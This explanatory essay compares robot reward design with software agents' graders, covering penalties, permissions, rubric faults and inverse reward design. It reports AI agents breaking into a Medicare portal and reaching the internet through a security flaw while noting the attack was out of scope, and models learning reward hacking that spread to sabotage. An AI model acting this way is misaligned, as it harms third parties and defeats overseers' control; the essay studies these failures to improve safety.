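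Constraints can also make a robot passive. The version with an ordinary speed reward often would not go when it had to climb real stairs sideways, and it succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. When Chane-Sane and colleagues turned the speed command into a constraint, success rose to 85%, but the share of time above the torque limit rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. In another version, they applied rules for a natural walking style everywhere instead of only on flat ground. Average success across the obstacles was 34%, compared with 79% for the ordinary version, because a robot can't climb onto a platform while keeping its body level.

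### What can replace mass, energy and wear?

Many of a robot's limits come with the machine. Kim and colleagues could read the limits on joint speed and torque from each robot's description file. No equivalent file lists everything a software agent must not do to a company's database or a stranger's website, so developers have to work out those limits themselves.

| What limits a robot | Digital substitute | What can get past it |
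|---|---|---|
| Reach and strength | Permissions for files, tools and websites | Harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Energy | Spending caps, or rewards that subtract costs | Costs that fall on other people |
| Slowness | Rate limits | Many agents, each below the limit |
| Wear and breakage | Approval for irreversible actions | Actions nobody recognised as irreversible |

A permission or spending cap limits an agent from outside its policy, as a motor's maximum torque limits a robot. A penalty in the reward can be outweighed by what the agent gains. Suppose success earns 1 point, and a forbidden shortcut carries a 0.2-point penalty but raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. The extra successes add 0.3 points on average, leaving a net gain of 0.1 points, so training favours the shortcut. Permissions that block the shortcut work however large that gain is.

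Approval has a cost as well, because somebody has to read each request. If an action goes wrong with probability p and does harm H, and asking costs a, then asking is worthwhile when

pH > a

assuming the person always catches the mistake. If asking costs 1 point and deleting a customer's only copy of a file does 10,000 points of harm, the agent should ask even when the risk is just above 0.01%. If a backup reduces the harm to 2 points, it should ask only when the risk exceeds 50%. Agents therefore need to know which of their actions people can undo.

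Software agents don't reliably learn from examples when to ask for confirmation. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small models to ask before making risky tool calls. A model that saw no description of the tools' effects associated the habit with particular tool names, and lost much of it with tools it hadn't seen. One of the paper's remedies is to include the effects in each tool's description. That requires good labels, and the paper cites a census of 98,291 registered tools in which labels were common but too coarse to explain what a call would do.

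### Charging agents for what they do

Without a penalty for tool calls, training can make an agent use tools indiscriminately. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on tasks that required tools. As its reward rose, the model became more likely to make up tool calls when it had no tools or only irrelevant ones.

The obvious remedy is to charge for every call, but Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that a uniform charge may discourage calls the agent needs on hard problems. They make the charge depend on how hard the problem is for the model. Let d be the share of attempts at a problem that fail, c the number of calls in an attempt, and c_min the smallest number in any successful attempt. The reward R then becomes

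R × [d + (1 − d) · exp(−β(c − c_min))]

where β sets the size of the charge. With β at 0.5, a successful attempt with two extra calls keeps 45% of its reward if 14 of 16 attempts succeeded, but 92% if only two did. At least two attempts in each group of 16 have no access to tools, which helps to show whether the model needs them.

On questions that required looking up facts, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty on calls averaged 2.08 calls, compared with 2.87 after ordinary training, and its score rose from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics, its score also rose, but it made no fewer calls (0.99, compared with 0.96). Chen and colleagues also changed how training weighted individual words, so the higher scores can't all be attributed to the penalty.

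Two other experiments better isolate the effect of the penalty. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) deducted 0.001 or 0.005 points for each token, or fragment of text, that agents used for planning. The agents planned less often and more briefly, but their scores hardly changed. The paper suggests that they had learned the task well enough not to write out their plans, which could be a problem for anyone who monitors agents by reading them. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), two agents trained with identical settings, except that one received a penalty weighted at one fortieth of the reward for success. After 100 training steps, the penalised agent repeated itself less, had explored more of its environment and succeeded more often. A small penalty can therefore encourage exploration, as long as it makes unproductive actions less attractive than useful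 ones.

None of these three experiments produced an agent too passive to finish its work. The Island Navigation models come closest, but they may have mistaken the water for the goal. The experiments also used small penalties, mostly for wasted effort, so they provide little evidence about the large penalties a developer might want for deleting data or sending money, which resemble the collision penalty in the button task. To detect passivity, developers have to measure it separately. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which studies agents that can quit risky tasks, scores safety and helpfulness separately. An agent that always quit would score well on safety but be exposed as useless by its helpfulness score.

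### Which limits were missing in OpenAI's incidents?

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It was researching public spending on medicines for internal work at OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's account, explains that the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without a password. The agent reached four government systems. Some of the files it accessed were not public, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

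A list of permitted websites might not have prevented this, because an agent studying medicine spending has a good reason to visit Medicare's statistics page. The agent needed a limit on how it used the site, one that let it request published figures but not run its own instructions on the server. Similarly, designers limit a robot's contact force as well as its reach, so that a robot permitted to touch an object doesn't crush it.

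Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents had requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, writing their queries and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read. A rate limit would have helped, but only if it covered all the agents together. The Jerusalem Post reported that more than 700 agents took part in another incident, the breach of the AI model repository Hugging Face. If each of 700 agents could make 100 requests an hour, a website could still receive 70,000 an hour. Rate limits would not have stopped the agents that left each other links on a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, because they made only about 30 edits between May and July. Those agents needed permission to read other people's websites but not to write on them.

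In the Hugging Face case, the limit existed but failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents that turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages, into a message board and later used a previously unknown security flaw in it to reach the internet without permission. No amount of training lets a robot exceed its motors' maximum torque, but a digital limit is itself a program, and a capable agent may find a flaw in it.

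People can also switch off a digital limit by accident. OpenAI says a misconfigured test environment gave its models access to the public internet during outside evaluations, much as in Anthropic's incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on such mistakes and on tasks that were too difficult or impossible. If an impossible task gives no credit for stopping, an agent loses nothing by trying ever more extreme methods. A robot's battery would eventually run down, but a software agent needs a limit on time or attempts, and some reward for reporting that it can't finish.

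### Copying, resetting and logging

Software also has safety advantages over hardware. A developer can give an agent a copy of a database, inspect its changes, and apply them to the original only if they are acceptable. If the agent ruins the copy, a program can restore it in seconds, whereas a roboticist has to order a replacement for a broken leg joint. Developers can also record every command and repeat an attempt from any point, so they can test a limit thousands of times before relying on it.

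Copies and resets protect only the systems that a developer controls. OpenAI could delete the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, but it couldn't make the files the agent had read secret again. Because agents are easy to copy, a developer can also run hundreds of them at once, which multiplies any mistake they share.

Logs are useful only if somebody reads them in time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its records only in mid-August, while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face breach. It notified the Australian government by emailing a public inbox on September 10, 84 days after the breach. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of them as critical, but had taken months to discover them.

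Faster detection doesn't guarantee a faster response. On June 27, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

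## How reliable is a designer's judgement of a reward function?

Almost every faulty reward described so far looked reasonable to the people who wrote it, and they usually discovered the fault by training a policy and watching what it did. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function within the past year, half of them most recently for a robot. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Eighteen judged the reward by watching the trained agent, which was the most common method. Only two had checked what scores the reward gave to example attempts, although this can be done without training anything.

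### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to design a reward for a small task. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares (36 for the first 12 participants), with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is for it to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks.

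A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest correct one gives 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every algorithm offered to participants could learn from it, but 97% of participants added hints anyway.

Of the 30 submitted rewards, 16 (53%) failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under the reward was not the intended one for at least some positions of the food and water. 25 of the rewards were correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each reward directly, so unlucky training can't explain the failures.

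One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. The resulting reward was:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

Each number looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. A rough sum shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid. An agent that walks there, eats for ten steps until it gets thirsty, and walks back earns about

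9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 3.7

If the agent spends the same 28 steps drinking, it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Even if it were thirsty for a tenth of that time, it would earn about 4.8. The trip also depends on luck, because the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. Under the simplest correct reward, the trip would earn 10 and drinking would earn nothing.

The participant had judged how good each state was, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Staying in a mildly good state therefore earned more total reward than reaching an excellent one, as in Marklund and colleagues' stepping stone example. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants compared how good individual states were, while about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

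Knowing about the problem did not always prevent it. One participant remarked that it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect the reward at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the same participant's reward function gave 0.5 for that state. The function was correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but wrong when they were in opposite corners.

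### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works with one learning algorithm, or one choice of settings, and fails with others, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They looked for it among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easiest layout. For 15 of them (68%), at least one of three standard algorithms did much better with a reward the participant had abandoned than with the one they submitted. In one case, an agent trained for 5,000 episodes spent about 138,000 steps without hunger using the abandoned reward, and about 1,000 using the submitted one.

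That figure shows that people often chose badly, but it is weaker evidence of overfitting, because the researchers didn't test the rewards with each participant's own algorithm and settings. The submitted rewards may have worked poorly there too.

Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the two rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's tau was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated and −1 means reversed. A developer who changes a training setting may therefore need to check the reward again, even if the task is the same.

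This evidence comes from one toy problem, and the participants had only an hour. Real projects allow more time but involve far more than four numbers.

### When a crash scores higher than staying parked

Published rewards for autonomous driving, a more serious task, have similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the middle of the lane or for not changing lanes. A car trained to avoid changing lanes may stay too close to an unpredictable pedestrian.

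Knox and colleagues propose eight checks a designer can make on a reward function. They studied ten of the papers more closely, often by writing to their authors.

| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee that it was safe |
| Does it rank attempts as people would? | 7 of 9 gave a crash a higher return than staying parked |
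| Does it accept too much risk? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | One car always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
| Is something important missing? | A reward for progress might ignore passengers' comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repairs overlap |
| Did designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 whose authors described the process |
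| Is the published description complete? | 1 of 10 |

The second check is probably the most useful, because it needs only arithmetic and often exposes a serious fault. The designer picks two attempts that everyone would rank in the same order and calculates the return of each. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space.

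Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 10 metres of a one-kilometre trip and loses 20 points in a collision. Crashing halfway gives 50 − 20 = 30 points and staying parked gives 0, so the reward ranks the crash higher. A penalty of 60 corrects the order, because the crash now gives −10.

The third check asks how much risk the corrected reward accepts. A successful trip earns 100 points, so a car that succeeds with probability p does better by driving than by staying parked if

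100p − 10(1 − p) > 0

or when p is above about 9%. The reward therefore favours driving even for a car that crashes on nine trips out of ten. At the break-even point, the car has a collision every 0.6 kilometres. For the break-even point to be one collision every 100,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be 10 million points.

None of the nine published rewards came close to that standard. Even the strictest would favour driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where the standard doesn't apply.

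A huge penalty could teach an unskilled car never to move, just as the high collision penalty kept Braun and colleagues' robot arms away from the button. Knox and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest either starting with a better policy or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The small penalty is only a temporary training aid, so the designer still has to decide what the true one should be.

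### Behaviour that nobody thought of

Comparing attempts in this way helps only if the designer thinks of the right ones to compare. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a project whose researchers wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking with damaged legs. They used simulated evolution to build a large collection of gaits in advance. To vary the gaits, they described each one by the share of time each foot touched the ground, then searched for the fastest gait for every combination of shares.

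One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground at all times. The team thought this was impossible, but the search found that the robot could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. The collection classes this as a valid solution because the robot did walk without using its feet. The measure worked as the researchers had defined it, and they were wrong only about what a robot could do.

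Such a belief could do more damage if it were built into a reward. If a designer penalised falls and assumed that a robot with no feet on the ground had fallen, the penalty would also apply to a robot walking on its elbows. If a designer used foot contact to limit how far the robot walked, a robot on its elbows would escape the limit.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions quickly, which lets developers try many more of them. Eureka, a system Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to search for a better reward function. A language model receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes a batch of reward programs. The system trains a policy with each one, keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task, and reports to the model how each part of that reward changed during training. The model then writes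 a new batch based on that reward, and the cycle repeats.

Eureka's search depends heavily on training runs, because it works by measuring the results of each reward and discarding the failures. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of Eureka on a task in which a robot presses a button. All eight rewards in the batch passed a check for coding errors, but the policies they produced had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The same model wrote both the best and the worst reward, so its first attempt may not be a good one.

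A measure of whether the robot achieved the goal can't distinguish a good method from a bad one. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave Eureka a task in which a humanoid had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package instead, which counted as a success by the measure Eureka used.

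The Reward Design Agent first divides the robot's instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on a package. After each round of training, a model that can interpret images scores videos of the robot on each subtask and describes what went wrong. The system then revises both the subtasks and the reward.

In one round, the humanoid pushed the package by leaning on it with its torso. The model noticed that the hands were barely touching it, and changed the reward for moving the package forward to

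forward movement × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If either hand loses contact, the product is zero and the robot gets no reward for moving the package. A separate reward for hand contact would have been less effective, because the robot could have gone without it and still been rewarded for pushing the package with its torso.

Lee and colleagues compared the systems on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. "Alignment" in the table is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the robot followed the instruction.

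| Reward | Tabletop: alignment / success | Humanoid: alignment / success |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written dense reward | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.47 / slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.42 |

Both automatic systems did better than the people who wrote the benchmarks' own rewards. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the automatic systems could try several rewards for each task and keep the best. Another weakness is that GPT-4.1 produced the alignment ratings from videos. The Reward Design Agent had used a related model, GPT-5, to evaluate videos during its search, so the search may have favoured behaviour that such models rate highly. People would have to rate the same videos to settle this.

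### High scores and strange movements

The BIRD benchmark, which *A Bird's-Eye View* introduced in October 2026, includes such ratings. Its developers, from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, reimplemented published reward-design systems in a single framework to compare them fairly. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for every system.

They compared six systems on simulated robot tasks. One called REvolve did best overall, but the differences among the others were mostly too small to be sure of. They also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

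- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last one
- giving the model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

Advice on how to write good rewards was among the 26 choices with no clear benefit, as were several of the developers' own ideas. The developers take this as a reason to test such ideas across many tasks before relying on them. Booth and colleagues' study of people fairly supports the same conclusion.

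Two of the developers then rated 257 video clips of trained robots without knowing which system had produced each one. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, for most tasks, whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they would expect. Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark's scores for tabletop tasks (rank correlation 0.78), but much less well for robots that care for patients (0.36) and humanoids (0.26).

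The humanoid tasks were walking and crawling. Of the 67 learned policies in the clips, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's human-written reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed frantically.

To check whether strange training results were to blame, the developers wrote two simple control programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much of the reference reward as the learned policies, so the fault was in the reference reward.

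The most worrying case was a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That would cause severe pain, but a person or model watching the video could easily miss it.

These ratings are a weak guide to what people in general would think, because there were only two raters and both wrote the paper. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But the force on the patient's arm was measured, not rated, and few people would call hopping backwards a normal way to walk. An unnatural movement isn't always a failure, as the elbow-walking robot shows, but naturalness matters here because the robots were supposed to walk and crawl.

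Claude Opus 5 also rated the clips for completion. Its ratings matched the human ones for policies with low benchmark scores. For policies with high scores, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human ratings differed by about 0.23. The benchmark's scores are faulty on some tasks, so part of the model's difference may come from cases where the model is right and the benchmark is wrong. If the difference does reflect poor judgement by the model, a search guided by the model will become less reliable as the robots improve.

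In some clips, the camera angle hid what the model needed to see, but the model rated them anyway. People noticed and rendered the videos again. The problem was much the same as in 2017, when a robot hand hovered in front of OpenAI's camera.

Language models are therefore better than people at producing rewards that raise a given score, at least when they can test many candidates. There is much less evidence that they are better at judging whether the score measures the right thing.

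### People who write tests and rubrics

Developers of software agents face the same problem when they write tests or *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model uses to score an answer. No one seems to have run an experiment like Booth and colleagues' with these developers, asking many of them to write a grader for the same task and then checking what each grader rewards. The evidence that they would make similar mistakes is therefore indirect.

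*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct account, and it draws on first-hand experience. It reports that rubrics written by language models often contain requirements that the task never mentioned. If a task has two real requirements and the rubric adds a third, an agent that does everything asked of it gets only two points out of three. Another common fault is criteria that depend on one another. An agent that picks the wrong date for a flight may also lose points for the price, the airline and the arrival time, and so lose four points for one mistake.

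They also advise against letting a model write the rubric and score the attempt in one step, because it then tends to write criteria that fit what the agent did. They informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in their verifier's agreement with human judgements.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failure closer to the mistake in the food-and-water task. In experiments on medical and scientific questions, models trained with rubrics learned to exploit a weak judge's errors, and a stronger judge greatly reduced this. But the criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and even with the stronger judge, answers became more complete while their accuracy, relevance and overall quality fell.

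Sensible criteria can add up to a bad score. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten facts that a good answer might mention. An answer with nine of the facts and three false statements scores 9, while one with seven facts and no false statements scores 7. Subtracting a point for each false statement changes the scores to 6 and 7. The paper proposes such penalties as a next step but doesn't test them. It also measures quality with a panel of language models, which may miss some of the same problems that the judge misses.

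Experienced developers miss faults too. Anthropic reviews its training environments before use, partly to catch anything that might encourage a model to seek power. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges some problematic environments got through and that it hasn't measured how well the reviews work.

Some researchers are less worried about imperfect graders. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that the training of language models is robust to erroneous rewards. That is plausible if the errors are random. If a grader gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whatever the agent does, then an agent that succeeds with probability p earns a reward with probability

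(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If a judge makes random errors at rate e, an agent that succeeds with probability p earns a reward with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. This rises with p as long as e is below one half. With an error rate of 10%, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time earns a reward in 58% of attempts, and one that succeeds 70% of the time earns it in 66%. But the formula doesn't apply when the errors follow a pattern, as with the judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments that accepted empty answers. Most mistakes people make in designing rewards also follow a pattern.

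### Checking a grader before training

Developers of software agents can check a grader with little extra work by running it on attempts the model has already made. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends doing this before any training. Its grader is a program that blocks an agent's action if it breaks company rules, such as those of a bank or travel firm. When the researchers replayed the untrained model's attempts, the program blocked legitimate actions on five tasks. They had trained with the rules unchanged, so they could measure the effect of these faults. In the training data, 71 attempts completed the task but appeared to break a rule. The agent had done nothing wrong in 26 of these, which were lost as good training examples.

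Replaying attempts shows which ones a grader accepts. To find out whether it also ranks them correctly, a developer can use the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced for this purpose. It extends Knox and colleagues' comparison of two attempts to a larger set. A person who knows the task ranks some attempts, or says which of each pair is better. The developer calculates the return of each attempt under the proposed reward and counts how often the two rankings agree. If there are P pairs on which they agree, Q on which they disagree, and no ties, the coefficient is

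(P − Q) / (P + Q)

This is Kendall's tau again, and the full formula also adjusts for ties. The coefficient doesn't change if the developer multiplies all rewards by a positive number, or adds potential-based shaping when the attempts being compared start from the same state. It shouldn't, because neither change affects which policy is best.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a car that earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a risky driver who succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes, so the average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks the risky driver above the parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. The four options form six pairs, and the reward's ranking agrees with most people's on five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

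Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps people choose the better reward. In the first, 11 practitioners had to choose between two rewards for the food-and-water task. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% with an added chart of the rankings. The expert's ranking of 12 attempts came from the task's true score, so the practitioners had the help of an expert who never made mistakes.

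The second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a harder task. Another 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time, one of the researchers had compared the attempts by hand. Policies trained with the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% if not. Only six people saw the coefficient and five did not, and results varied greatly within each group. The average and standard error for the group of five match those of one perfect result and four complete failures.

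Both groups could see the return of every attempt, so the coefficient only summarised information that everyone had. People with the coefficient still adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for those without it. Other researchers use the coefficient where training a policy would take too long. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to evaluate learned rewards, on the grounds that it is a strong measure if the attempts are numerous and varied enough.

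Variety matters because a reward can have a high coefficient and still contain the one mistake that training will exploit. Suppose a reward ranks twelve attempts, which form 66 pairs, correctly except that it places a cheat just above the best honest attempt. Only one pair is in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (65 − 1)/66, or 0.97, yet training would favour the cheat. A developer should therefore check which pairs are in the wrong order, especially near the top, as well as the overall figure.

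A check on a reward function may find no faults if the comparison is too easy. While developing a new system, BIRD's developers checked whether each proposed reward scored an expert's demonstration higher than random movements. The check rejected none of about 600 rewards, and they eventually dropped it. Luo and colleagues' check for the drawer robot was more informative because it tested for a specific failure the robot had already shown.

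Neither study of the coefficient involved software agents, but the method needs only recorded attempts and a person to compare them. For a coding agent, a developer could rank a dozen attempts that include a genuine solution, a genuine attempt that failed, a program that recognises the test cases and an honest report that the tests are faulty. If the grader gives the report the same score as the failed attempt and gives full marks to the program that recognises the tests, the developer can correct the grader before the agent trains on it.

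## Does it help that a language model can understand what was meant?

Developers will miss some faults in a grader however carefully they check it, so it would help if the agent could make up for them. The brick-flipping arm couldn't, because its inputs were positions, angles and speeds, which didn't show what stacking was for. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of people building things, fixing programs and complaining about bad work. If a developer tells it to make the tests pass, it can infer that the developer wants working software, and it could aim for that even where worse software would pass the tests.

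Robotics researchers worked out a formal version of this idea years before language models became software agents.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which her reward doesn't mention. If the shortest route crosses the lava, a robot that follows the reward literally will drive through it.

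Alice wrote her reward for places without lava. In those places, a reward with a penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same driving as one without, so the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is harmless. To express this mathematically, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

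Here V is the true reward that a robot would earn in that setting by following the written one, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose Alice could have written either a penalty or a bonus for grass. In her test area, the penalty leads the robot across no grass and the bonus leads it across five squares. If each square of grass is really worth −1 and β is 1, she writes the penalty with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. If each square is really worth +1, she writes the penalty with probability 0.7%. A robot that started with these two values equally likely can therefore be 99.3% sure, after seeing the penalty, that Alice dislikes grass. Every reward she might have written leads the robot across zero squares of lava, so lava's value doesn't change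 the probability of her writing any of them, and the robot learns nothing about it.

The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the highest worst-case score. Suppose it gets 20 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step. One route takes 8 steps and crosses two squares of lava, and another takes 12 steps and avoids the lava. The robot considers three values for a square of lava equally likely.

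| Value of a lava square | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | 8 |
| 0 | 12 | 8 |
| +10 | 32 | 8 |
| Average | 12 | 8 |
| Worst case | −8 | 8 |

The cautious robot goes around the lava, but a robot that maximises the average drives through it, just like one that follows the written reward literally.

In simulated grid worlds, this method reliably kept robots off the lava when they had a sensor for each type of terrain, and it also worked when they had only raw measurements and no lava detector. It did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The labels were not a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements, which made it harder for the robots to find a reward that fitted the intended behaviour and to judge how uncertain to be.

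Another test resembles reward hacking. Two sensors agree about every square during training, but later one registers lava as a target and the other registers it as grass. The cautious robot drives to a square that both sensors register as a target. A coding agent faces a similar choice when passing the tests no longer means the bug is fixed.

The robot's caution would also make it avoid good things it doesn't recognize, such as a pot of gold. The method also assumes that the written reward works well in the setting the designer had in mind. Alice's reward does, but the brick-stacking reward doesn't, since the arm flipped the brick in the same simulator Popov and colleagues were using. A robot using inverse reward design would have taken the flipping as evidence that they wanted flipped bricks. To correct that mistake, it would need some other source of information about the goal, such as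 an understanding of the word "stack".

### Showing the designer the hard cases

A robot that is unsure about its goal can also ask. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same kind of inference while the designer is still working on the reward. Their program looks through many possible environments for the one where the designer's response would be most informative:

information gain = H(before) − E[ H(after) ]

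H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the lava example, three equally likely values give an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A map with lava on the shortest route could remove up to 1.58 bits of uncertainty, while another map of grass and dirt would remove none. The designer sees how the robot behaves in the chosen environment and revises the reward, and then the program searches again.

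He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts, who designed rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. The experts' rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, when the program chose the environments than when the environments were random or had the most crowded roads. Some of the revealing cases looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. In others, it narrowly avoided a collision, which broke none of the seven rules used to count violations.

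The program can choose only from environments that someone has supplied, so it would never show Alice lava unless lava was already in the collection.

### Models that know a hack is unwanted

Language models can often recognise a hack without any of this machinery. In 2025, METR found that models which had hacked its tasks said, when asked, that this was not what the user wanted. An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that a model had considered the user's wishes while it was working, but the Hugging Face breach provides evidence from the time of the act. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) recounts from METR's later investigation that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers even though they noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

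GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected the shortcut in every written dilemma but took it in most of its coding attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 never took it on the same coding tasks, so a model can both recognise a hack and refrain from it.

In inverse reward design, engineers make the robot infer the intended goal and then plan for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm receives the grader's score but not the model's inference about what the user wanted. A model inclined against hacking may try it less often, but each successful hack still gets the full reward.

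Disapproval may only delay the problem. Suppose each training update multiplies the odds of hacking by 1.2. A model that starts out hacking in 1% of attempts reaches 50% after about 25 updates, and one that starts at 0.01% gets there after about 51. If the starting rate is so low that no hack occurs during training, the algorithm has no hacking to reinforce, and understanding the goal does protect the model.

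### What a model learns from hacking

Unlike a robot arm that learns to flip a brick, a language model that learns to exploit its reward may also behave worse in unrelated settings. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in coding environments with known loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes, and then also misbehaved in other settings, where they reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

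MacDiarmid and colleagues found that changing the training prompt to present hacking as acceptable largely kept it from leading to other misconduct, although the models still hacked. This method is called *inoculation prompting*. In their experiment at Meta, Hu and colleagues used prompts that ranged from permissive to harsh. The most permissive asked the model to hack at every opportunity, because this would help the developers understand their environments. A milder version said the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The harshest said that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would use such hacks.

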